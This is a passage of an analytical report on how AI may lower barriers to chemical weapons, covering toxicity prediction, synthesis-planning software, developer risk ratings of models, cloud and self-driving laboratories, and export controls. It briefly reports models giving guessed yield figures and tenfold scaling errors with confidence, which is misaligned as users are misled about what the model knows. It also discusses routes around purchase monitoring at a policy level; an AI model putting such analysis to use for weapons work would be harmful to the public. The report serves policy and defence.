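The working group was more confident about these models. The OPCW report says their accuracy in predicting toxicity is often higher than the rate at which repeated animal tests give the same result. Its main example is a 2018 study by Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues, whose models reached an average balanced accuracy of 87 per cent across nine kinds of toxicity test, while repeated animal tests gave the same result 81 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful chemicals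 and the share of harmless chemicals that a model classifies correctly.

This is an impressive result for ordinary chemical safety, but it is weak evidence about new weapons. The method uses "read-across", which means inferring a chemical's hazards from similar chemicals that people have tested. It needs close relatives for comparison, and a truly new molecule may have none. Also, balanced accuracy measures how well a model sorts chemicals into categories, not how well it ranks the most poisonous ones.

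Even a model that was right 87 per cent of the time would produce many false leads if the real targets were rare. Suppose it had that success rate for both harmful and harmless chemicals, and screened a million new molecules, of which only 100 had some exceptional level of toxicity. It would correctly flag 87 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 130,000 others. There would be roughly 1,500 candidates for every real one, and only further work could tell them apart. If one molecule in a hundred were a real target, there would be about 16 candidates for each.

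The second case is closer to what happens when a user steers a program towards known poisons. The odds improve because the molecules resemble chemicals that people have studied, but that resemblance also makes the results less new. The predictions are least reliable for the designs that would most surprise defenders.

The working group's report gives some reasons for caution. It says AI models can predict the lethality of hypothetical compounds, and cites work on nerve agents by Keunhong Jeong, a member of the group. But it also says that very little public information exists about the four newest entries in Schedule 1, all nerve agents. There are therefore few published measurements for training models on such chemicals or checking their predictions. Elsewhere, the group described the OPCW's AI Research Challenge as a first step towards understanding how far such computer-generated data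 can be trusted, which suggests that the question was still open.

Design programs also have limits. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures*, a 2025 review, describes a model for designing medicines whose best version produced valid molecules only a quarter of the time. Other kinds of design program do better, and all of them are likely to improve as data accumulate. A government could also reduce the errors by making compounds, testing them and feeding the results back into the model, but only if it already had the chemists and laboratories that AI is supposed to make less necessary.

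### Does AI lower the expertise needed?

The working group said that the 2022 experiment showed how such models, in some configurations, can reduce the expertise people need to explore dangerous areas of chemistry. It also said that public property-prediction tools make it "increasingly feasible" for people with little formal training in chemistry to pick out new or hypothetical toxic chemicals for further consideration.

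The 2022 experiment only partly supports the first conclusion. The specialists who ran it used a program they had designed themselves, so it showed that the work took experts very little time but did not test what a beginner could do. The specialists thought that a person would still need some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology to produce something harmful, but that anyone who could write code and understand a model's output would find the task much easier than before.

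Writing code is less of an obstacle now. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a 2026 paper, says that anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge can use machine learning in chemistry, and that large language models built into autonomous systems can automate harder tasks. A beginner could probably get a design program running with much less effort in 2026 than in 2022.

The beginner would then have a list of molecules but no good way to judge them. An experienced chemist can often see that a proposed structure would fall apart or be impossible to make, and knows which predictions to doubt. The beginner could only find out by making and testing the molecules, which is the most difficult and dangerous part. The working group's first conclusion is therefore sound if "explore" means generating candidates. Its second conclusion is harder to accept, because identifying the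 dangerous candidates requires reliable predictions or good judgement, and the beginner may have neither.

A beginner who only wants the name of a very poisonous chemical can find one in a library without AI, so a list of 40,000 new and untested molecules helps them very little.

### Do new molecules escape the ban?

Some experts worry that AI could make the treaty out of date. *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*, a 2025 article, argues that the Schedules suited the weapons of the late twentieth century but are too rigid for chemicals with new structures. The working group noted that known chemical warfare agents have thousands of possible relatives, some of which may be just as lethal but fall outside the current controls. The Schedules will always lag behind if people can design new molecules in hours and states take years to amend the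 Schedules.

Brackmann and colleagues answer that a new chemical invented by AI would still be a chemical weapon if somebody used it as one. This is legally correct, because the general purpose criterion covers toxic chemicals whether or not the Schedules list them.

The Novichok nerve agents are a precedent that did not involve AI. *The Blurred Lines* says that developers designed them so that they would not match listed chemicals. When attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the family was not on the Schedules. The OPCW still investigated and confirmed the identity of the chemical, and states later added four entries to Schedule 1 in an amendment that took effect in 2020. The ban already applied before the amendment, but states now had to declare the newly listed chemicals, and inspectors could check for them.

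Article I of the Convention prohibits states from developing chemical weapons, as well as from producing or using them. A military programme that designed new agents on a computer could therefore break the treaty before it made any of them. The Convention does not say when design becomes development, so lawyers could disagree about whether the ban covers a project carried out only on a computer. A company that studies misuse in order to warn people is in a very different position, because its purpose is protective.

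The Convention also requires each state to apply the ban to people on its territory through criminal law. If a country's law named only the scheduled chemicals, it might not cover a new molecule, but that would be a flaw in the country's law, not in the treaty.

The main gap is in detection. Routine checks would probably miss a new agent, as they would miss compound X, until somebody reported or used it. Identification may also take longer. According to the OPCW report, current detection relies heavily on comparing samples with libraries of known chemicals, which contain only a fraction of the molecules that exist. Specialist laboratories can still identify an unknown substance, but doctors and emergency crews may have to act before they get the answer.

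Adding chemicals to the Schedules would close only a small part of this gap. States could not sensibly require declarations for thousands of molecules that nobody makes, and publishing a list of the most dangerous designs would help people trying to make chemical weapons. The working group instead proposed that the Secretariat map the chemicals related to known agents, so that it could recognise them sooner.

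### Why use a new agent when old ones work?

Perhaps the best reason to doubt the scenario is that attackers can already choose from many known agents. Brackmann and colleagues, citing *No chemical killer AI (yet)*, M. M. Blum's reply to the 2022 paper, point out that chemists know how to make the traditional agents and have published some of the methods. Following an established method is easier than developing a new one. Von Csefalvay adds that existing agents are already lethal enough, so an attacker gains nothing from a more toxic molecule.

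The objection is very strong for a small group that wants to kill people and has little money or training. Such a group would take on a research project with uncertain results to replace something that already works. If it cannot make a known agent described in decades of literature, it is unlikely to succeed with a molecule that nobody has made.

This argument is weaker for governments, which may want a new agent because it is harder to detect or trace. The Novichok agents show that at least one state thought this was worth the effort. Von Csefalvay agrees that a chemical that escaped controls or normal detection would interest attackers, but he thought the models of 2022 did not help with that. He also argues that the use of a familiar agent can be easier to deny, since many others could have made it. States have used both new and old agents, so the appeal of a new one probably depends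 on the operation.

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok agents with ordinary chemistry, long before these AI programs existed. AI might have saved its chemists time, and could help a similar programme today to examine more candidates. The governments with the most reason to want a new agent are therefore often those that least need AI to find one. Small groups that lack chemists have little reason to want a new agent.

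Some groups have money and some trained chemists but lack a state's resources. One was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that released sarin, a known agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A similar group might consider a new molecule if governments had made the usual ingredients too hard to buy. A design program could suggest molecules, but they would be useful only if the group could make them.

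## Does AI remove the practical obstacles to making a chemical weapon?

A design program gives its user the structure of a molecule. To turn that structure, or a known agent, into a weapon, someone still has to find a way to make it, get the materials and equipment, do the work without being poisoned, and produce enough to cause harm. AI clearly helps with the first of these tasks. There is much less evidence about the others, and some of it is contradictory.

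### How software plans a synthesis

Chemists wrote the reaction rules for the early retrosynthesis programs by hand, while newer programs learn them from records of past experiments. The software compares the molecules before and after each recorded reaction and stores the changes in their bonds as a pattern. A pattern might show that a molecule containing a certain group of atoms can be made from two simpler molecules. The number of records supporting a pattern may range from a handful to thousands.

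Some programs write each molecule as a string of letters and symbols. Without storing explicit patterns, they learn to turn a product's string into the strings for its ingredients, much as translation software turns French into English.

Suppose a chemist asks for a route to the painkiller from the earlier example. The program finds the patterns that fit the painkiller, and each one gives a possible last step and the simpler ingredients it needs. The program then repeats the process for each ingredient, ending a branch when it reaches chemicals that a supplier sells. With ten plausible options at each of six steps, there are a million complete routes.

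No program can examine every route in detail, so a learned model estimates which branches are promising. The program explores those first and turns to the others if those fail. It then ranks the complete routes by features such as the number of steps, the price of the starting materials and how often chemists have reported similar reactions.

### Why a route is not a working process

Developers often count a target as solved when every branch of the proposed route ends in a chemical that suppliers sell, although nobody has tried the reactions. A rule learned from one set of molecules may fail on another because a different part of the molecule reacts first or the product falls apart. Chemists rarely publish failed reactions, so the program has few examples of what to avoid. Many published records also leave out small details that the chemist thought too obvious to write down.

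Losses accumulate with each step. If each of six steps turns 70 per cent of the material into the wanted product, about 12 per cent is left. If one step yields only 10 per cent, less than 2 per cent is left. The chemist also has to separate the product from everything else in the flask and confirm that it is the right substance, which takes instruments and practice.

Larger quantities bring new problems, such as removing heat. A tank the same shape as a flask but ten times as wide holds a thousand times as much liquid, with only a hundred times as much wall. Each litre therefore has a tenth as much surface through which to lose heat, so a reaction that was easy to control in the flask can overheat in the tank. Drug companies employ engineers and build trial plants to solve such problems, even for well-understood products.

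The software is still useful to a chemist with a laboratory, who can discard the poor routes, test the rest on a small scale and go back to the program when one fails. The time it saves depends on how well the user can test its suggestions.

### The working group's argument

Most of the past obstacles the working group named, such as the need for tacit knowledge, precursors and equipment, arise after someone has planned a route. According to the OPCW report, AI can now help people find routes, choose ingredients and improve reaction conditions, and can therefore "lower technical barriers to synthesis planning".

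That conclusion is well supported as a claim about planning. Chemists built these tools to make planning easier, and industry is adopting them quickly. The group found them in commercial online services, in software that companies install on their own systems, in free programs that anyone can run, and inside automated laboratories. Some vendors do little or nothing to check who their users are, and when someone runs a free program on a private computer, no vendor is there to notice a suspicious request.

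Elsewhere the report makes the broader claim that AI is reducing the need for expertise in general. It says that digital systems are taking over route planning, the choice of conditions and repeated optimisation, and that AI and automation may "deskill" complex tasks. The evidence for this is weaker. The group cited only one paper for its statement that AI can automate parts of chemical planning that used to depend on tacit expertise, and that paper, by Cindy Groff-Vindman and colleagues, is about AI and synthetic biology. The reviews of automated chemistry that the group cited mostly describe well-equipped laboratories, where experts choose the problem and can step in when something goes wrong.

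Better planning could also weaken the other barriers, such as access to materials. The group suggested that the Secretariat use retrosynthesis software to look for routes to known agents that start from chemicals outside the Schedules, which could reveal "blind spots" in verification. If inspectors can find these routes, others may be able to as well. A set of OPCW slides also lists circumventing controls and disguising illicit purchases among the potential risks of AI. The group gave no example of anyone using AI in these ways, and a route that avoids the Schedules still has to work in the laboratory.

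### Can a model supply tacit knowledge?

Suppose a student correctly follows the written procedure for the painkiller, but the mixture stays cloudy. The student is stuck because the procedure does not cover this problem. Software that produces more text, however good, seems unlikely to help.

But people use "tacit" for several things. One is manual skill, which takes practice. Much of the rest is knowledge an expert could explain if asked the right question at the right time. A general-purpose AI model can answer such questions. The student can describe or photograph the cloudy flask and ask what to try next.

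A recent reanalysis of a biology trial supports this view. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that large language models from 2025 often gave beginners wrong advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not all that held them back. Models from 2026 gave better advice. Nobody has shown the same for chemistry, but the result is a reason not to assume that beginners fail only because they lack practice.

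This kind of help still has limits. A beginner may not notice the detail that matters, and so can't tell the model about it. Learning by trial and error is also dangerous with highly toxic chemicals. Someone who makes a mistake with a nerve agent may die or attract the attention of a hospital and the police.

### What Aum Shinrikyo achieved

Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of these arguments because it made chemical weapons without a state's help, long before this software existed. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed people from its weapons programmes for their 2011 history, *Aum Shinrikyo*.

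The group had far more resources than most terrorists. It recruited science graduates, bought chemicals and equipment through companies it controlled, and spent millions of dollars on a plant meant to make sarin by the tonne. The plant never worked as planned, and the programme had repeated accidents. The group did make smaller amounts, and in June 1994 it used sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. It destroyed most of its stock early in 1995, when it feared a police raid. The sarin it released on the Tokyo subway that March came from a new, poor-quality batch that members had made in a hurry. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

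People who think the practical barriers are high can point out that the group had money, graduates and a purpose-built factory but still could not produce the quantities its leaders wanted. A smaller, poorer group would presumably have done worse.

The same history also supports the opposite view. Aum's leading chemist had a master's degree and no experience with weapons, yet the programme went from its first work on sarin to a lethal attack in little more than a year. The group was able to find a route and make a small amount. Aum's biological programme killed nobody, and Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons are probably easier than biological ones for such a group to obtain.

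Planning software would probably have made little difference to Aum, since it already had a synthesis route. Advice on running the plant might have mattered more, because that was where the group failed. But its leaders also rushed the work and insisted on secrecy, which better chemical advice would not have changed. Aum was also lucky that the Japanese police were slow to investigate a religious organisation. A similar group today might have less time to recover from its mistakes.

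### What happens when one step gets easier

Simple arithmetic shows why experts can agree that AI makes planning easier and still disagree about the danger. This table uses invented figures for an attack that needs four steps, all of which have to succeed.

| Situation | Planning a route | Getting materials and equipment | Making the chemical | Producing enough to cause harm | Chance that everything succeeds |
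|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.12% |
| AI helps with planning | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.48% |
| AI also helps in the laboratory | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.96% |

The last column is the product of the other four. AI has made success eight times as likely, yet more than 99 per cent of attempts still fail. People will quote whichever figure supports their view of the risk from AI. The expected number of successes rises from about 0.01 to about 0.1 if ten groups try, and from about one to about ten if a thousand try.

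The hardest step also limits the overall chance of success. Even with perfect planning and laboratory work, that chance would be only 3 per cent, because the group would still have to get the materials and produce enough of the chemical. This limit is the best argument for controls on materials.

The model leaves out a great deal. For example, a group that fails at a step can often try again. If each group gets three independent tries at every step, the chance of success without AI rises from 0.12 to about 4.2 per cent. In this example, repeated tries help far more than AI does. AI could also make each try quicker, allowing more tries in the same time. But every extra purchase or accident gives the police another chance to notice.

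It also treats all groups as alike, although a group that is good at one step is likely to be good at the others. If 99 groups had a 10 per cent chance at each of four steps and one group had an 80 per cent chance, the average chance per step would be 10.7 per cent. Using that average for all four steps suggests that roughly one attempt in 7,600 would succeed. The true figure would be about one in 240, and nearly all of the danger would come from the one capable group. Aum was such a group, so an estimate based on the average group would have understated its chance of success.

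AI could also change the number of people who try, which is fixed in the table. An attempt can also partly succeed, as when Aum fell far short of its plans but still killed people.

### What chemists can do with a general-purpose model

Trials in which people attempt the same task with and without AI could provide the estimates in the table, but the working group's chapter on synthesis and automation cites no such trial with a general-purpose model. Developers and evaluators have since published some evidence, most of it about answers and plans.

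The closest thing to a proper comparison comes from Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers and governments. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test that the company built with advice from US government experts. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification, all of which could serve legitimate research or harmful work. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them.

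People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent without AI and about 48 per cent with it. The company also tested more than 30 models on their own. The models averaged about 50 per cent, and the best reached about 67 per cent.

This is real uplift, and the test covers only chemistry. The participants are also suitable because they know some chemistry but are not specialists. Yet even with AI they got more than half the answers wrong, and they did slightly worse than the average model alone. They may have ignored good advice, accepted bad advice or used a weaker model. Whatever the reason, having access to a capable model does not mean a person can perform as well as it does.

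The test does not show whether the graduates could have made anything. A correct answer about purification is some evidence that a person could purify a substance, but the test does not measure practical skill or access to equipment and supplies.

Sehwag also reported that models often recognised a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. The questions were chosen to have legitimate uses, so a model that refused them all would be of little help to honest chemists. The models' ratings of how serious a question was agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. This is more worrying, because a developer that relies on a model's own judgement to separate harmless questions from harmful ones would make many mistakes.

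### How developers rate their own models

Anthropic divides the risk into two categories, CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

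Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, placed the model in the lower category, CB-1. The card's summary presents this as the company's judgment, but the fuller discussion says that the model's category is difficult to determine with full confidence and that the company had treated earlier, weaker models as CB-1 to be cautious. The rating is therefore partly a decision about which safeguards to apply, and is not a measurement of how much the model helps.

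For the chemical part of the assessment, Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios using a version of the model without its safeguards. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time.

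The ratings varied so widely among so few chemists that any average is meaningless. The experts may have tried different problems, asked better or worse questions, or had different ideas of what a web search can find. There was no control group working on the same scenarios without the model, which might have shown who was right. The chemists are also specialists who can judge the answers, but their ratings don't show what a beginner could do with them.

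In their comments, the specialists said they thought the model was very strong at reviewing the literature and at high-level planning and logistics. But its first plans were too optimistic, it made tenfold scaling errors, and some of its yield figures turned out to be guesses. It readily corrected itself when a user objected. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans.

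This suggests that AI helps experts more reliably than it helps beginners, at least with a difficult project. It also fits the history of Aum, which had trouble scaling up production. A model that confidently gives quantities that are wrong by a factor of ten could have made the group's problems worse.

The automated tests that Anthropic used for its rating all covered biology, specifically viruses, DNA and RNA, and none covered toxic chemicals. The company reported that Mythos 5.1 led on most of its scientific benchmarks, including one on organic chemistry, but that benchmark tests ordinary scientific ability. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged Anthropic to expand its tests with human participants, develop new ones with other organisations and commission independent risk assessments. Larger panels would be especially useful in chemistry,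 where one person's score can change the overall result.

OpenAI also assesses biological and chemical risk together. In *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a 2025 product, it rated the product "High" in this combined category as a precaution. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this. Helping someone make a chemical weapon would not meet that definition, even though the category's name includes chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is also rated "High", according to Notebookcheck, but the rating alone doesn't show how much the model helps with chemistry.

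*Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentary on AI safety tests, argues that using biological tests to judge chemical danger is risky because chemical and biological weapons need different materials and supply chains. A combined rating could miss a rise in chemical risk if the biological results did not change. The commentary also notes that most chemical tests only check whether a model knows about dangerous chemistry, can reason about it or refuses to discuss it.

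Its first criticism is convincing. A small amount of a virus can multiply, but a chemical weapon needs enough material from the start. Large-scale production therefore matters more for chemical weapons, and a test of knowledge about viruses provides little evidence about it. The biological results could overstate or understate the chemical risk.

### Where newer models have changed the picture

Several more capable models have come out since the working group's mandate ended in December 2025. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* (June 2026), which also covers Mythos 5, reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The statement covers chemical and biological weapons together, so it is weaker evidence about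 either one alone.

By November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, which it also placed below the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of two team exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In each, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. The results suggest that the time saved on research plans is growing faster than the quality of the plans, but they are only indirect evidence about chemical weapons because the exercises did not involve making toxic chemicals.

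Mowshowitz agreed with the rating but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would change it, and doubted that its methods would catch a sudden jump in ability in time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, so two models with the same rating may have been judged against different thresholds.

These results change the picture given by the working group, which described planning software, property prediction and automated laboratories largely as separate tools, each with its own users. A general-purpose model can now read the literature, suggest a plan, discuss what went wrong and help to organise the work in one conversation. In the four-step example, it might improve every step a little, and small improvements multiply. Raising each of the four chances by half would make success about five times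 as likely, while quadrupling only the chance of a good plan would make it four times as likely.

The group's proposed list of synthesis-software vendors also looks too narrow now. Someone seeking help with chemistry in late 2026 may never deal with any of those companies, so the list would also need to include developers of general-purpose models.

The group's account of materials, equipment and scale has held up better. Published results show that models are giving better answers and helping people write plans faster, but they don't establish whether a current model's advice would enable a beginner to complete a difficult chemical process.

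## What do remote and self-driving laboratories change?

A person who cannot do the laboratory work could pay for somebody else's machines to do it. Cloud laboratories sell that service, and self-driving laboratories also make some of the decisions a chemist would make between experiments. The working group worried that both could hide the purchases of chemicals and equipment that have traditionally revealed weapons programmes. Much of the risk depends on how closely the laboratories check their customers, and there is little public evidence on this.

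### An order, from account to result

Suppose the chemist with the painkiller has no laboratory and turns to a cloud provider. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) describe the usual steps in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, a paper mainly about export controls that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in May 2025. The chemist opens an account by giving personal details, a company or university affiliation and a means of payment. The provider can then check the customer, for example by asking the university whether the person works there.

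Next, the chemist uses the provider's software to set out the experiment in detail. The provider can now check the request, either automatically against lists of controlled chemicals or by having someone read it. Gault (2026) argues in *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* that oversight is harder when reviewers look at single ingredients or steps instead of the whole experiment. Gault's program, a proof of concept from a hackathon, examines complete procedures for chemical as well as biological hazards. It can't show that such screening works, but the argument is sensible, because a chemist who read the whole painkiller procedure could probably tell what it was meant to make.

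The materials come either from the provider's own stock or from the customer. At Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the largest commercial providers, customers ship in their samples and can choose from more than 200 different instruments, according to Smith and Hou's *How Emerald Cloud Lab is revolutionizing the laboratory using AWS*. The provider knows what is in its own stock, and it can test or refuse what customers send.

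Then the robots run the experiment, while technicians do the tasks that are too hard to automate or not worth automating. The chemist often sees the data almost immediately and can adjust the instructions, so a careful provider reviews the changes as well as the original order. At the end the chemist downloads a report. Sometimes the provider also ships a physical product, which gives it a last chance to check. Because data alone cannot poison anyone, this may be the most important check for a chemical weapon.

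### How a self-driving laboratory chooses its next experiment

In the example so far, the chemist reads each result and decides what to try next. In a self-driving laboratory, a program makes that decision. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes a 2022 system that looked for better conditions for a common reaction that joins two molecules. The system could choose from 924 combinations of 11 pairs of starting materials, seven catalysts, three solvents, two bases and two temperatures.

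Testing every combination of reaction conditions would be slow. A common shortcut is Bayesian optimisation, in which a model estimates the yield of every untested combination and the uncertainty of each estimate. The program uses both to pick each new batch of experiments, and usually finds good conditions after testing a small share of the combinations.

The 2022 system found conditions that gave substantially better yields than the ones chemists commonly used, but people still had to measure out the liquids, load the vials and analyse the products by hand. Other systems automate more of the physical work. In 2020 a mobile robot carried out 688 experiments in eight days while searching for catalysts that produce hydrogen from water. A system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designs molecules, makes them, measures properties such as the colour of light they absorb, and uses the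 measurements to design the next set.

Tobias and Wahab rank self-driving laboratories on a five-level scale. Most are at level 3, where they can run repeated cycles and need people only when something unusual happens. At level 4, the system can also revise the hypotheses a scientist gave it. At level 5, it would need only a broad research goal, but nobody had built such a laboratory when Tobias and Wahab wrote in 2025.

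### What they can make, and how common they are

Most published work with self-driving laboratories is optimisation of the kind just described. A person chooses what the system may vary, and the system searches within those limits. If the painkiller mixture stays cloudy because a starting material is impure, an experienced chemist would suspect the material, but a program that controls only the temperature and the solvent will keep adjusting those.

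Cloud laboratories have similar limits. Brockmann and colleagues note that customers still need laboratory experience to define an experiment properly and foresee where it may fail. A remote customer cannot watch the flask, and for some techniques the necessary robots don't exist. Emerald's own staff say its equipment is geared towards biotechnology, so a customer with a chemistry project may find fewer useful instruments there than the total number suggests.

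Cloud laboratories also handle only small quantities. Brockmann and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that anyone could produce chemical agents on a military scale in one without detection. They see the main risk in development and testing, and expect scaling up production and turning the chemical into a weapon to remain significant hurdles. Aum Shinrikyo made small amounts of sarin but failed at large-scale production, the step where a cloud laboratory would have helped it least.

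Self-driving laboratories are now common in research. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry*, a 2025 review, says too many are under development to name. Cloud laboratories that outsiders can use are much rarer. In April 2025 Jeffrey Lee and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations. According to the summary on RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page, they also discussed how the technology could help people develop chemical or biological weapons.

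The figure of 15 probably overstates how many laboratories outsiders could use. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the 15 are internal platforms of private organisations. It names only three main providers that serve outside scientists: Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks. Even three may be too many, since Tobias and Wahab report that Strateos has ended public subscriptions to its laboratory.

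Access is also expensive. Tobias and Wahab say subscriptions start at about $50,000 a month, compared with roughly $800,000 to equip one's own laboratory and $80,000 a year to maintain it. According to the forum post, Emerald's contracts start above $250,000 a year. Aum, which spent millions on its sarin plant, could have paid either price, but most small groups could not.

New customers also have to learn the provider's programming language and adapt their procedure to its machines, usually with help from its staff. The post concludes that this effort is worthwhile for somebody who wants to run the same procedure many times, but rarely for a one-off job. The post is about biology, but the same reasoning applies to chemistry, since making a single batch of a known agent is a one-off job, while these laboratories are better suited to work such as testing hundreds of reaction conditions.

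AI is reducing the need for programming skill. Coscientist, a research system partly based on OpenAI's GPT-4, could plan chemistry experiments and write them in Emerald's programming language. More recently, GPT-5 helped direct thousands of protein-making experiments at Ginkgo and cut their cost by 40 per cent, although Ginkgo's engineers still had to adjust some ingredients by hand. Tobias and Wahab expected cloud laboratories to offer AI systems that take orders in plain language, and were unsure only about when. If they do, a lack of programming skill will keep out fewer people, so cost and the provider's own checks will matter more as barriers.

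### Why purchases may reveal less

Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon in their own laboratory has to buy chemicals and equipment, and a supplier or customs officer may notice. The OPCW report argues that a person could in principle combine planning software with a remote laboratory to obtain a complex molecule without handling the ingredients or operating any equipment. Monitoring purchases might then give "only a partial picture". The report adds that less reliance on human skill could also change the traditional signs of a weapons programme, and it recommends that the OPCW monitor automated laboratories.

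The laboratory would buy the chemicals on the user's behalf. A supplier might question an unknown individual who ordered an unusual precursor, but would have much less reason to question a laboratory that buys hundreds of chemicals for hundreds of projects. An employee of the laboratory would then be best placed to notice something odd. Routine declarations would not help much, because laboratories use most chemicals in quantities far below those that lead to inspections.

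The group therefore suggested that controls inside the digital systems could complement older kinds of monitoring. These controls would cover who may log in, which jobs the laboratory accepts and what records it keeps. The group's reasoning about what could happen is sound, but it gave no example of anyone using a cloud laboratory for a weapon. The small number of open laboratories also makes the problem less pressing than the report's general language about widening access might suggest.

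Brockmann and colleagues draw a useful distinction, which the working group did not, between how governments and small groups would benefit. A government with few researchers and no advanced laboratory could significantly increase its ability to develop weapons. A small group could save time and manage with fewer skilled people, but would still lack large quantities of the chemical and a way to spread it.

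### When instructions cross a border and materials do not

Export controls are governments' main tool for stopping weapons-related goods and knowledge from leaving their territory. The Australia Group, made up of 42 countries and the European Union, coordinates its members' lists of controlled chemicals, equipment, software and technology. These controls work best on physical shipments. A chemist who posts a listed precursor to a laboratory abroad needs a licence, and customs can open the package. But nothing physical crosses the border if the laboratory already has everything in stock and the chemist wants only data.

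The law covers only some information, and the exceptions are broad. The table summarises how Brockmann and colleagues think the rules might apply to each part of an order.

| What the parties exchange | When controls might apply | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Samples and finished products | The item is on a control list, or the sender knows or has learned from the authorities that it may be for a weapons programme | The provider may know little about the purpose of an unlisted item |
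| Instructions for the experiment | They contain information required to develop a weapon | Ordinary laboratory code is unlikely to meet this test |
| Results | The same test applies | Most results are early research, and basic science is exempt |
| Use of the provider's software | The software is controlled and the country treats online access as an export | Countries disagree, since the software never leaves the provider's servers |
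| Help from the provider's staff | The help counts as technical assistance | Running an automated service does not clearly fit the definition |

Part of the legal difficulty is defining an export. The rules were written for a seller who sends an item or know-how to a buyer, but a cloud laboratory performs a service, and the sensitive result may not exist until the experiment is over. Neither the laboratory nor its customer can be sure at the start whether it will export anything that needs a licence.

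Many countries punish breaches of export controls only if the exporter acted intentionally, which may be hard to prove when a provider's machines simply ran a customer's code. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that governments contact the laboratories and explain the rules, partly so that companies cannot later claim they did not know them. They also want the Australia Group to discuss how licences should apply to cloud services, and the European Union to publish guidance with realistic examples.

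These gaps in export licensing don't make the work lawful. If the laboratory is in a country that belongs to the Convention, that country's criminal law must cover chemical weapons made there, wherever the instructions came from.

### Easier to supervise than a private bench?

A cloud laboratory may be a poor place to do something illegal. In a private laboratory, the people making the weapon may be the only witnesses, but a cloud laboratory's systems record every action and all the data, which investigators can examine later. Its staff work around the machines, so they have a personal interest in knowing what is in them. The owners can turn a customer away, and one scandal could ruin their business.

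Tobias and Wahab think that commercial cloud laboratories will probably guard against misuse better than unattended machines with remote access, if only to protect themselves. Coscientist's developers also considered fully monitored cloud laboratories safer than machines merely connected to the internet, though they warned that their system could let people with bad intentions and little knowledge carry out harmful experiments. They had worked with Emerald, which gave them a stake in the matter as well as first-hand experience of how such a laboratory operates.

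The argument is convincing for a small group, which would have to show its work to strangers who are free to refuse it, but it depends on those strangers understanding what they see. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, who later co-wrote the paper on AI-designed toxic molecules, compared cloud laboratories with ordinary contract research companies. Cloud customers specify the exact details of their experiments themselves, and the provider does not necessarily know what those experiments are.

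Records are also of little use unless someone reviews them. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, a RAND study of record-keeping for design software, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) noted that institutions have limited capacity to review such records and act on them. A laboratory that runs thousands of experiments would have the same problem. Full records are likely to be more useful for investigating a customer already under suspicion than for identifying a new suspect.

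The market may also be moving away from shared laboratories. Strateos now installs its systems on its customers' premises, and R&D World describes Ginkgo's offer to drug companies as "Build Your Own Lab" with a cloud service on top. A company that runs its own automated laboratory no longer has an outside provider watching its work. This hardly matters for a large drug company, which already has laboratories and safety officers. But the argument that supervision is easy depends on laboratories being shared, so it doesn't apply to every automated laboratory.

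### Keeping a person responsible

Tobias and Wahab judged the safety and security concerns about self-driving laboratories "surmountable" if the owners act early, protect their systems against hackers and keep people ultimately accountable. They focused mainly on accidents, sabotage and AI systems that depart from their instructions, and deliberately left out the familiar concerns about ordinary cloud laboratories. Their conclusion therefore does not contradict the RAND and SIPRI papers, which are about customers with bad intentions. They tested no safeguards, so their conclusion is a reasoned opinion.

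Their central proposal is that a knowledgeable person should review and approve every experimental plan and all the code, and that the system should then prevent any changes to what that person approved. A supervisor should be able to stop any experiment, and the laboratory should report signs of malicious behaviour to the authorities. They also asked developers to provide plain-language summaries so reviewers can quickly see what they are approving.

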